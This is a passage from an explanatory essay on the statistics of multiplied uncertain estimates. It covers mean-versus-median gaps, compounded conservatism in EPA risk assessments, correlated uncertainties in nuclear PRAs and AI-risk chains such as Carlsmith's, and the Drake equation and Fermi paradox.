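$$\text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The geometric mean is also $e^{\mu}$, because μ is the average logarithm. The mean is higher because a step up in the logarithm adds more to the quantity than an equal step down subtracts. A step of one unit up or down multiplies or divides the median by 2.72. The average of the two results is 1.54 times the median, so errors that are balanced in the logarithm still raise the mean.

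For independent factors, the variances of the logarithms add, so σ² for the product is the sum of the factors' σ². The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so a factor whose 95th percentile is ten times its median has a σ of ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, and a mean 2.7 times its median. The table shows the results of multiplying several such factors.

| Number of factors | Mean ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ median | Chance of falling below the mean |
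|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 76% |
| 3 | 19 | 54 | 89% |
| 6 | about 360 | about 280 | 96% |

With six of these factors, the mean is above the 95th percentile because a few products are so large that they outweigh all the rest. If three best guesses are medians, multiplying them gives the median of the product, which is a factor of 19 below the mean. These factors would have to be rates or counts, as some of Drake's are. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits their upward spread and keeps the gap between mean and median in the six-step chain to a factor of 2.4.

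No simulation is necessary to fill in a table like this. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, a forum post, gives a shortcut for estimates made on the back of an envelope, which follows from adding the variances. Take the ratio between two percentiles, such as the 95th and the 5th, for each factor. If those ratios are $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the same ratio for the product is

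$$R = e^{\sqrt{(\ln r_1)^2 + (\ln r_2)^2 + \cdots}}$$

For three factors that each span a ratio of 100, R is about 2,900. Multiplying the three ratios together would give a million, but that assumes all three factors reach their extremes at once.

### What stays fixed when a range gets wider

People who add uncertainty to multiplied estimates have come to opposite conclusions about its effect. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found that it made the risk look lower. Baker and Tatom, in *Uncertainty Modeling Enhancement Concepts in Quantitative Risk Assessment Methodology*, list among the explosives model's faults that large uncertainties could push the estimated risk "unreasonably high".

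Much of the conflict arises because analysts hold different quantities fixed and use different summaries of the result, such as the mean, median or geometric mean. The six-step chain can show both effects, starting with the probability of every step known to be exactly 60%.

| Each step | Mean of product | Median of product | Chance that the product is below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for certain | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% |
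| 30% or 90% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| 40% or 90% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 34% |

The second row keeps each step's mean at 60%, so the mean of the product doesn't change and the median falls. The third row keeps each step's geometric mean at 60%, since √(0.4 × 0.9) is 0.6, which leaves the median of the product unchanged and raises the mean. Uncertainty therefore lowers risk if we compare the medians of the first two rows, but raises it if we compare the means of the first and third.

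An analyst can also lower the mean by adding only lower values. If "60%" becomes "30% or 60%", the mean of each step drops to 45% and the mean of the product to 0.8%. These means fall because the analyst has become more optimistic about every step. The same happens when a range extends further below the original value than above it because it is capped at 100%. Anyone who presents such a change as an effect of uncertainty needs evidence that the original numbers were too high on average.

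This choice made a large difference in the explosives model. Its scientific submodels produce one value for each factor, and for years the method treated those values as medians of lognormal distributions. Each factor's uncertainty therefore multiplied the estimated risk by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Baker and Tatom say that some of the people who built the submodels had not meant their outputs as medians, in which case the method raised the estimated risk "without cause". When they treated the same values as means in four test cases, the results fell by between 41% and 94%, the largest cut being a factor of about 16. With a mixture of lognormal, normal and triangular distributions, whose tails are shorter overall, the mean fell by only 14% to 36%.

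The next revision of the method will make the change, but this will affect which sites are approved. For people with no part in the explosives work, the rules allow a yearly risk of death below one in a million. Suppose a site's point estimates multiply to half of that. If the estimates are medians, and one factor has a 95th percentile ten times its median, the mean risk is 1.3 in a million and the site fails. If they are means, the site passes however uncertain the factors are. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty will no longer affect approvals unless the rules add a second limit, on something like the 95th percentile.

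That remedy can fail when the distribution is very wide, because more uncertainty can then help a site meet the second limit. If the mean of a lognormal stays fixed, its 95th percentile rises as the distribution widens until it reaches 3.9 times the mean, at which point it is 15 times the median. Further widening lowers the 95th percentile. Conway and colleagues suggest that the 95th percentile might be a hundred times the mean, but this is impossible for any quantity that can't be negative, because the top 5% of the distribution would then contribute at least five times the mean by itself.

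### Multiplying cautious values

Cautious analysts often multiply pessimistic values for every factor, which usually makes the product much more pessimistic than any of those values. Suppose three independent lognormal factors are each set at their 95th percentile, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation σ. The logarithm of their product is then 3 × 1.645σ above its median, but its standard deviation is only √3 × σ. The product is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, at about the 99.8th percentile. With two such factors it would be at the 99th percentile, and with six at the 99.997th.

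If each 95th percentile is ten times the median, the cautious estimate for three factors is a thousand times the median of the product. The product's 95th percentile is only 54 times its median, so the estimate is about 19 times too high. Using the 83rd percentile of each factor would have given the 95th percentile of the product. The overshoot shrinks if one factor dominates. For example, if one σ is five times as large as the other two, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives the 98.7th percentile of the product. The overshoot disappears if the factors always rise and fall together.

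The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had this problem in its Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous-waste sites. Its assessors estimated people's exposure by multiplying quantities that each required an assumption, and many of the assumptions were protective. For example, GAO's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), testimony from Congress's audit office, noted that EPA generally assumed people might one day live on the contaminated land. MA DEP's *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), from the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, listed "compounding conservativeness" among critics' complaints across the country.

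Burmaster and Harris argued in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) that EPA's guidance undermined its own policy. Under the policy, no more than 5–10% of the people exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above the agency's target after the clean-up, which in effect sets the target at the 90th to 95th percentile. But they said assessors following the guidance would combine cautious assumptions in a way that went beyond even the "reasonable maximum exposure" the agency said it was aiming for, so sites would need far more cleaning than the policy required. In the lognormal example, setting three inputs at their 95th percentiles would leave about 0.2% of people above the estimate instead of 5%.

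Bogen (1994) stated the general result in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* and also called it "creeping safety". If an assessor multiplies the same upper percentile of several independent inputs, the result is a higher percentile of the risk, by an amount that depends partly on the number of inputs. This can make protection inconsistent, which is a stronger objection than excessive caution. Two sites assessed under identical rules can end up with different levels of protection merely because one assessment has more inputs, and readers can't tell from either total how cautious it is.

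EPA kept using cautious point estimates. Under its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), an assessor may not need a simulation if a calculation known to overstate the risk still gives a result clearly below the level of concern. Compounding doesn't change the conclusion in that case, because a more accurate estimate would be even lower. A simulation becomes useful when the cautious estimate is above that level, because the excess may come from conditions at the site or from the compounding of cautious assumptions. The assessor should then report both results and mark where the point estimate falls on the simulated distribution. The agency's mid-Atlantic office also kept point estimates, making simulation an optional addition to them in *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, though it conceded that single values give little information about uncertainty.

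Many of EPA's percentiles describe differences between people, such as how much water they drink, which assessors can measure with a survey, while the percentiles in an AI risk chain describe only an analyst's doubt. The arithmetic is the same for both, and it applies to low values as well as high ones. Three 5th percentiles multiply to about the 0.2nd percentile. Carlsmith's totals of 0.1% and 40% are therefore much less likely than the individual values behind them, unless his doubts about the steps are closely linked. In the chain of six steps, each equally likely to be 30% or 90%, there is only a one in 64 chance that all six are low, and the same chance that all six are high.

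### How many draws the mean needs

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the mean from a limited number of draws, so the result varies from run to run. The typical error is the standard deviation of the product divided by the square root of the number of draws. For the six-step chain, the standard deviation is 7.8 percentage points, so 10,000 draws give an error of about 0.08 points. About 95% of runs would put the mean between 4.5% and 4.8%, which is accurate enough for an estimate of this kind.

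Skewed products without an upper limit need far more draws. With three lognormal factors whose 95th percentiles are ten times their medians, the error after 10,000 draws is still about 19% of the mean. Reducing it to 1% would take about 3.6 million draws. With six factors, half of the mean comes from the largest 0.03% of products, or about three draws in 10,000. A run of 1,000 draws has roughly a 74% chance of containing none of them, so most such runs will give a mean that is much too low. The median of the same six-factor product has an error of only about 4% after 10,000 draws.

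*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* describes estimating the typical size of such a sum as, in principle, an extreme-value problem, which depends on the largest terms. It also notes that Monte Carlo methods naturally handle a mix of very small and very large numbers, which makes standard numerical integration impractical. Simulation is therefore a reasonable tool for these products, but the analyst has to check that the estimated mean has converged.

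EPA advises assessors to use more draws than they think necessary and to repeat the simulation with different sets of random numbers. For complex models, it also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's distribution into slices and draws from all of them, so that the run includes the extremes of every factor. If the factors are independent, an even better check is to multiply their means and compare the product with the simulated mean. Baker and Tatom made a similar comparison for the explosives model, between the mean calculated from formulas and the mean of 50,000 simulated risks. With lognormal factors, the two means agreed to within 1% in all four test cases.

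More draws reduce only sampling error. According to EPA's guidance, analysts usually have the least information about the tails of their input distributions. In a very skewed product, those tails determine most of the mean, so a simulation can give a stable estimate of the mean that depends mainly on the parts of the inputs for which the analyst had the least evidence.

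## When the uncertainties are linked

The mean of 4.7% for the six-step chain assumes that learning the true value of one step would tell the analyst nothing about the other five. That assumption is hard to defend for AI. If it turns out to be very difficult to build systems that don't seek power, that would directly raise the value of Carlsmith's third step, and probably his fourth as well, because developers would release more systems with the flaw. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have examined similar links between Drake's factors.

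In the extreme case, a single unknown fact determines the probabilities of all six steps, so they are either all 90% or all 30%, with equal chance. Each step has the same distribution as before, but the product is now either 53% or 0.07%, with a mean of 26.6%. The chance that all six steps are low rises from one in 64 to one in two.

### The covariance term

For any two factors, linked or not,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[(X-E[X])(Y-E[Y])\big]$$

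The covariance is positive if the two factors tend to be above or below their means together. It is zero if they are independent, which gives the rule from the previous section. If the two steps are always equal, both are 30 percentage points above their mean of 60% or both are 30 points below it, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the mean of the product is 36% + 9% = 45%. If one step were high whenever the other was low, the covariance would be −0.09 and the product would always be 27%.

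Links can also make steps offset each other. For example, if AI systems misbehave openly and early, heavy damage (step 4) may be more likely, but people would have more warning and might contain the damage (step 5). The table shows how far links could move the result of the six-step chain without changing any step's own distribution.

| Link between the six steps | Mean of product | Geometric mean of the probabilities | Chance that the product is below 3% |
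|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three are at 90%, but nobody knows which | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Independent | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| All six are equal | 26.6% | 2.0% | 50% |

Links don't affect the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 2.0% in every row. (The geometric mean of the odds changes a little, reaching 2.8% in the bottom row.) A mean can't be below the geometric mean, so 2.0% is the lowest mean that any pattern of links could produce. The highest is 26.6%, because the mean of a product of positive factors is greatest when they all rise and fall together.

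Whether linked uncertainties raise or lower the estimate depends on the form of the model. If either of two separate routes is enough to cause catastrophe, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the overall probability is 84% when the two values are independent. When they are always equal, it is 75%, because it is more likely that neither route leads to catastrophe. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems with several components, derives both effects from the same covariance term.

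It also points out that with three or more components, individual failure rates and pairwise associations don't determine the chance that at least two fail. Similarly, the individual distributions and pairwise correlations of uncertain factors don't determine the mean of their product. Suppose each of three steps has a probability that is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and knowing one probability tells us nothing about either of the others. The mean of the product is 24.3% if the number of steps at 90% is always odd, and 18.9% if it is always even. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, but full independence would give a mean of 21.6%.

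Lognormal factors are easier to handle. If their logarithms jointly follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σᵢ and correlations ρᵢⱼ, then

$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n] = E[X_1]\,E[X_2]\cdots E[X_n]\; \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\Big)$$

Linking the uncertainties doesn't change the median of the product, but it can greatly change the mean and the upper tail. The next table uses three factors, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median.

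| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | Mean ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0 | 19 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 110 |
| 0.5 | about 360 | about 280 |
| 1 | about 6,800 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which few people could confidently distinguish from zero, triples the mean. At a correlation of 0.5, three factors have as large a gap between mean and median as six independent ones.

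### Conditional probabilities that already include the link

An analyst can also reach 26.6% without simulation by multiplying six single credences, provided that each is conditional on the earlier steps. In the fully linked example, the high case (every step at 90%) and the low case (every step at 30%) start out equally likely, so step 1 gets 60%. Step 1 is three times as likely in the high case as in the low case, so if it happens, Bayes' theorem raises credence in the high case from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Step 2 then gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%, and the later steps are calculated the same way.

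| Step | Credence in the high case, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

This isn't special to the example. Write Pₖ for the uncertain probability of step k. The right credence in step k, given that the earlier steps happened, is

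$$\frac{E[P_1 P_2 \cdots P_k]}{E[P_1 P_2 \cdots P_{k-1}]}$$

Multiplying these credences together gives the mean of the full product, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. With two steps, the second credence is E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)/E[X], which is 60% + 0.09/0.6 = 75%.

Good conditional credences therefore need no correction for linked uncertainties. If Carlsmith allowed for what the earlier steps would reveal about the world, his 5.1% already accounts for any correlation between his uncertainties. Using his credences as the means and then adding a positive correlation would count the link twice.

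People may not make the full adjustment. By step 6, they have to imagine a world in which five fairly alarming things have already happened, and consider what that world is likely to be like. Failing to do this is the first version of the multiple stage fallacy. In the linked example, someone who answered 60% at every step would get 4.7%, which is too low by a factor of 5.7.

The adjusted credences also give only the mean of the product. If an analyst puts an independent distribution around each one, centred on 60%, 75%, 84% and so on, the simulation will have the right mean but the wrong spread, because the true product is either 53% or 0.07%. To get the distribution right, the analyst has to use the unadjusted ranges and model the link between them.

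### Mixing answers from different people

Synthetic estimates can lose the link between uncertainties even if every respondent answered the conditional questions correctly. Suppose half the people in a survey are certain of the low case and give 30% at each of six steps, while the other half are certain of the high case and give 90%. Because they are certain, they don't change their answers as the steps happen. If the analyst multiplies each person's own answers together, the totals are 0.07% and 53%, with a mean of 26.6%. If the analyst instead draws each step from a randomly chosen respondent, the mean product is 4.7%, and most of the products mix 30% and 90% answers in combinations that nobody in the survey believes.

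Mixing does less harm when respondents share the same doubts. If everyone is unsure between the two cases and adjusts correctly, they all give 60%, 75%, 84% and so on, so it makes no difference whose answer the analyst uses at each step. In an intermediate case, half the respondents start with a 20% credence in the high case and half with 80%, and all of them adjust as the steps happen. Their own totals are 10.7% and 42.5%, which still average 26.6%, but synthetic estimates average 23.0%. The size of this gap depends on how much of the uncertainty is disagreement between people.

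The loss occurs because respondents update their beliefs, but the analyst never updates the weight on each respondent. If step 1 happens, that is evidence in favour of the people who thought it likely, so their answers should count for more at step 2. In the survey with two groups who have no doubts, the weight on the high group should rise from 50% to 75%, which raises the pooled probability of step 2 to 75%, the same as for the single analyst. Synthetic estimates keep both groups at 50% throughout. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* pooled its survey this way, although its respondents' answers were somewhat correlated across steps.

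### One failure rate for several components

Nuclear engineers encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in 1981, and US guidance now calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains it using data from the 1981 paper. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment.) Drouin and colleagues wrote the guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which still listed it as the latest version in August 2026.

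In their example, a system has two motor-operated valves in parallel and fails only if neither opens. Nobody knows the exact probability X that a valve of this type will fail to open, but it is the same for both valves. Even if neither valve can affect the other, and both fail with probability X² for any given X, the uncertainty about X is shared. The mean probability of system failure is therefore

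$$E[X^2] = E[X]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

This is the covariance formula with Y equal to X, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The mean of X is 1.5 in a thousand, so treating the valves' failure probabilities as independent gives a mean of 2.3 in a million for the system. The correct mean is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Assuming independence also understates the variance by a factor of 50.6, which makes the standard deviation about seven times too small. The error in the mean grows with the number of valves. If X is lognormal, a third identical valve in parallel would raise the factor of 2.7 to about 19.

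A flood that disables both valves at once is a different problem, which nuclear assessors call common-cause failure. Drouin and colleagues warn that accounting for one kind of correlation does not account for the other, so a model needs to include both.

Their remedy is to group all the events whose probabilities come from the same data. In each round of the simulation, the computer draws one value per group and uses it for every event in that group. Two sets of pumps with separate failure records go into separate groups.

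The link can also affect which risks stay in the model. A plant model has so many combinations of failures that assessors usually discard the rarest, such as those with an estimated frequency below one in a billion per year. If they treat a pair of valves like these as independent, they might estimate its contribution at 0.5 in a billion and drop it, when the correct mean would be 1.3 in a billion.

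For a whole plant, the effect is often small. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. The effect can still be significant for particular accidents, such as several valves rupturing together.

EPRI also gives rules of thumb for when the correlation will change the total by less than 10%. Suppose an accident requires two linked failures, and the 95th percentile of each failure probability is three times its median. The change stays below 10% if such accidents make up less than about 18% of the total risk. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the limit drops to about 2%. The 18% follows from the lognormal formula, because fully linking two factors with the threefold spread raises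 the mean of their product by 56%, and 18% of 56% is about 10%.

The Carlsmith chain has no such protection, because its whole risk comes from one product, with no other terms to dilute the effect of linked steps. Its probabilities are much larger than a valve's, so they can't vary by such large factors. Fully linking two steps, so that they are both 30% or both 90%, raises the mean of their product by only 25%. But six steps form 15 pairs, and linking them all in the example multiplies the mean by 5.7.

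### Simulating linked factors

The clearest method is to draw the shared cause first. In each round, the simulation might sample whether AI systems are hard or easy to make safe, then draw the probability of every step from a distribution that depends on the answer. Suppose the two answers are equally likely. If safety is hard, each step's probability has an 80% chance of being 90% and a 20% chance of being 30%. If safety is easy, those chances are reversed. Each step's probability is still equally likely to be high or low overall, but the correlation between any two is 0.36 and the mean of the product is 11.5%.

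This method requires the analyst to name the cause, give a credence to each of its possible states, and supply a distribution for every step in each state. Six steps and a cause with two states require 12 distributions. The method also assumes that the steps are independent once the cause is known, so if the analyst leaves out an important cause, the simulated steps will be too independent. The advantage is that readers can see why the steps are correlated, and someone can investigate the cause.

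Analysts who can't identify what causes the links between factors can still specify how strong the links are, using a correlation matrix and a copula. A copula is a rule for joining separate distributions into a joint one without altering any of them. With the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, the computer draws a set of correlated values from bell curves, one for each factor, and converts each value to a percentile. It then takes the value at that percentile in the corresponding factor's distribution.

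Six factors have 15 pairwise correlations, which must be consistent with one another. If steps 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do steps 4 and 5, then the correlation between steps 3 and 5 must be at least 0.62. Most people have no feel for such numbers, but an analyst can estimate them indirectly by asking an expert, "If you learned that step 3 was at the 90th percentile of your range, what would your new median be for step 4?" If the new median is at the 74th percentile of the expert's original range for step 4, the correlation in the Gaussian copula should be about 0.5.

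The correlation set in the copula may differ from the resulting correlation between the factors. In the 30%-or-90% chain, setting it to 0.5 for every pair gives a correlation of only a third between the steps' probabilities, and a mean of 11.4%. The choice of copula is also an assumption. Two copulas with the same correlations can differ in how often several factors reach extreme values in the same round, and a very skewed product gets most of its mean from those rounds. The Gaussian copula makes these joint extremes increasingly rare towards the ends of the distributions, and the analyst may have no evidence for that.

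With survey data, the analyst can instead pick one respondent in each round and use all of that person's answers. The analyst then doesn't have to specify correlations or explain why the answers are linked, but can only use respondents who answered every question. A survey of 42 people can give at most 42 different products, so the tails depend on very few people. The method also preserves the links between a person's answers, whatever their cause. Someone may give high answers throughout because they have a coherent view of how AI will develop or because they are gloomy by temperament, and the analyst may want to keep the first kind of link and remove the second.

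### Checking whether the links matter

A quick test is to run the calculation once with independent factors and once with all of them rising and falling together. If both results would lead to the same decision, the exact strength of a positive link doesn't matter. This is often the case when the ranges are narrow. If each of the six steps is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the mean is 4.7% with independent steps and 5.2% with fully linked ones. If each step is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the means are 4.7% and 26.6%, and few decisions would be the same at both.

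Parameters that offset each other need a separate check, because the link between them can reduce the mean below what it would be if they were independent. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) warns that assuming independence between two such parameters may exaggerate the chance of extreme combinations. It recommends assuming independence only where an analyst can defend it. Probability bound analysis computes upper and lower bounds on the distribution of the result when some or all of the links are unknown. The paper compares eleven scenarios, and the bounds were widest overall in the one that left the links between blocks of parameters unspecified.

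*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) applies a similar test to a pressure tank, calculating its probability of failure with independent events, with a mixture of dependence assumptions, and with unknown dependence. Bounds calculated with unknown dependence can be too wide to be useful because they allow for patterns of links that nobody considers plausible. For the six-step chain, the mean could be anywhere from 2.0% to 26.6%. The analyst can narrow this range by ruling out some patterns, for instance by arguing that no plausible cause would make exactly three steps high.

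For a survey, it is natural to compare the products of each person's own answers with the products after shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents. Repeating the shuffle a few thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone could produce. The analyst should compare the arithmetic means and the spreads, because shuffling a complete set of answers doesn't change the geometric mean of the probabilities. Anyone who checked only the geometric mean would conclude that the links had no effect, even in the survey where shuffling cuts the arithmetic mean from 26.6% to 4.7%.

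## The Drake equation and the chance of an empty galaxy

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even a small chance of a civilisation arising around each one would seem enough to produce many. Some should be much older than ours and have had time to send signals or travel here, but astronomers have found no trace of any. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

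According to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, Fermi never made the claim known as the Fermi paradox, which Senator William Proxmire cited in 1981 as a reason to end NASA's search for alien signals. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos (2013) spelled out the paradox's premises, including that ours is not the only technological civilisation in the galaxy, that it is typical (so others started earlier), and that interstellar travel is not too hard for a slightly more advanced civilisation.

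Many proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox assume that other civilisations exist but hide or destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues object that such a mechanism would have to be extremely reliable. If a million civilisations arose and 99% of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. They instead ask how confident anyone should be that other civilisations exist at all.

Researchers had put distributions into the Drake equation before. Claudio Maccone gave each factor a range and derived a roughly lognormal distribution for N, and Nicolas Glade and colleagues modelled the appearance and disappearance of civilisations as a random process. Forgan (2008) simulated whole galaxies star by star in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, with 100 runs for each of three hypotheses. When life could spread between planets of the same star, an average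 of 37,965 advanced civilisations arose over the galaxy's lifetime, with a standard deviation of only 20 between runs. When life could start only under four strict conditions, the average was 361 and the standard deviation was 2.

Runs of the same hypothesis agreed closely, but the results for the two hypotheses differed by a factor of 105. Forgan warned that his results were precise but not necessarily accurate. The small standard deviations measure chance variation within a galaxy whose rules are known, whereas the Fermi paradox depends on uncertainty about those rules, which apply to every planet at once.

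### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely and no links between the factors. Someone who uses the midpoint of each range gets 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations, N, is then 100, and the chance that there are none is

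$$(1 - 10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

On these numbers, an empty galaxy would be almost impossible to explain.

Using the distributions instead of the midpoints leaves the mean of N at 100, because the factors are independent. But in a Monte Carlo simulation, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The mean comes largely from a minority of high draws. The median of N is about 9, and N is below 100 in 82% of draws and below 1 in about a quarter.

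For any particular N, the chance of an empty galaxy is very close to $e^{-N}$. An analyst who doesn't know N has to average $e^{-N}$ over its possible values, which is not the same as calculating $e^{-N}$ at the average N. The curve $e^{-N}$ is convex (it bends upwards), and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average:

$$E\big[e^{-N}\big] \;\ge\; e^{-E[N]}$$

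To see how large the gap can be, suppose N is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The mean is 100, as before. But the galaxy is certainly empty in the first case and almost certainly not in the second, so the chance that it is empty is 50%. Raising N from 100 to 200 hardly affects the answer, because the chance of an empty galaxy was already negligible at 100. Lowering N to 0 changes it completely. (The Carlsmith chain lacks this effect, because there the probability of interest is the product itself and not a curved function of it.)

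The 21% figure also assumes that every star shares the same nine unknown values. If each star had its own values, drawn separately from the same ranges, the highs and lows would average out over 100 billion stars and the chance of an empty galaxy would return to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The stars share unknown values in the same way that the two valves in the nuclear engineers' problem share one unknown failure rate. Assuming shared values is reasonable for the origin of life, since the same chemistry applies everywhere.

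### Two distributions for N

Sandberg and colleagues obtained ranges for the real Drake factors in two ways. First, they collected dozens of published estimates of N, which ran from 0.0003 to 100 million. About 64% of these were above 100, and anyone who accepted one of those would face a paradox at least as severe as the one in the invented example.

The synthetic estimates they built from these publications have a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them are below 1. About 10% are below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough that we would probably be alone in the observable universe, which has tens of billions of times as many stars as the Milky Way. The 10% figure is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%, compared with 27% to 52% for the 30% figure.

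The paper uses the chance that N is below 1 as a stand-in for the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The two differ because, even when the expected number of civilizations is 1, there is a 37% chance of none. Averaged over the whole distribution of N, the difference is only about 1%.

Some published values may already depend on the silence that the exercise is supposed to explain. Frank Tipler, for example, argued in 1980 from the absence of alien probes that no other intelligent beings exist. If a low value came from an argument like that, using it in a prior and then updating on the silence would count the same evidence twice.

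For the second analysis, the authors chose ranges themselves from the scientific literature on each factor.

| Factor | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | log-uniform |
| $f_p$, fraction with planets | 0.1 to 1 | log-uniform |
| $n_e$, habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | log-uniform |
| $f_l$, fraction of those with life | nearly 0 to 1 | from a lognormal rate |
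| $f_i$, fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | log-uniform |
| $f_c$, fraction of those detectable | 0.01 to 1 | log-uniform |
| $L$, years detectable | 100 to 10 billion | log-uniform |

This gives N a mean of 27 million, the product of the means of the seven factors. Putting that mean into $e^{-N}$ gives a chance of an empty galaxy with nearly 12 million zeros after the decimal point. But the median of N is 0.32, with a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰. These figures express uncertainty about N before the silence is taken into account. They remove the paradox because an outcome that was given a 52% chance shouldn't be astonishing.

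### The origin of life

Most of the spread in the second analysis comes from $f_l$. Sandberg and colleagues treat the start of life as a random event that happens at some average rate, which makes the fraction of suitable planets with life

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

Here V is the volume of suitable chemical mixture on a planet, t is the time available, and λ is the number of times life starts per unit of volume and time. The product λVt is therefore the expected number of origins of life per planet.

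They put the uncertainty in t at about three orders of magnitude, because the right conditions might last for 10 million years or 10 billion. They put the uncertainty in V at 20 or more orders of magnitude, since the chemistry might work across much of a planet's surface or only in thin, concentrated films near a source of heat. The rate λ is by far the most uncertain. They use the rate at which bacteria divide as an upper limit. To illustrate how low λ might be, they imagine a moderately large protein folding by random search, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to do so, but evolution could not have helped before life began.

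A simplified calculation shows how such large ranges arise. RNA, a molecule that may have both carried genes and performed chemical functions in early life, is a chain with four possible units at each position. Suppose the first self-copying chain had to have one exact sequence, but nobody knows whether it was 50 or 200 units long. The probability of forming it by chance then differs between the two lengths by a factor of 4¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. If many different sequences would work, the probabilities are much higher, but nobody knows how many would.

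The authors took the total uncertainty in λVt to be at least 200 orders of magnitude. They represented it with a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a median of one origin of life per planet, which they describe as generous to their opponents.

With a distribution this wide, $f_l$ has about a 98% chance of being either below 1% or above 99%, and the two are almost equally likely. If it is above 99%, life appears on nearly every suitable planet, so N depends on the other six factors and is usually well above 1. If life appears on hardly any, N is usually far too small for anyone else to exist in the observable universe.

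Changing the distribution of $f_l$ while keeping the other six shows how much the result depends on this choice. The first row of the table is the published result, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Assumption about the origin of life | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal rate, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude | 52% | 38% |
| Lognormal rate, standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude | 41% | 10% |
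| $f_l$ log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 64% | 1% |
| $f_l$ log-uniform from 1% to 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Life on every suitable planet | 10% | 0% |

The right-hand column depends almost entirely on the lower tail of $f_l$, so critics of the paper have good reason to object that its figure for the observable universe follows from one loosely justified standard deviation. The result for the galaxy is much more robust. Even if life starts on every suitable planet, there is a 10% chance that N is below 1, because civilisations might be rare for other reasons or stay detectable only briefly. That chance is high enough to remove most of the surprise of an empty galaxy.

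The table also helps explain why Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, got different results when they re-ran the second analysis. They found 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe, instead of 52% and 38%. They attribute the gap to the unusually flat tail of the original distribution, but the units are a more likely cause. The calculation gives 48% and 26% if the standard deviation is 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude.

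### Crowded or empty

A different argument also leads to a distribution with one peak near zero and another near one. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined testing whether an unknown chemical dissolves in a long row of beakers of water. One would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in nearly none, because a result near half would require the small differences between beakers to fall right at the chemical's tipping point. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, apply the same reasoning to planets. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

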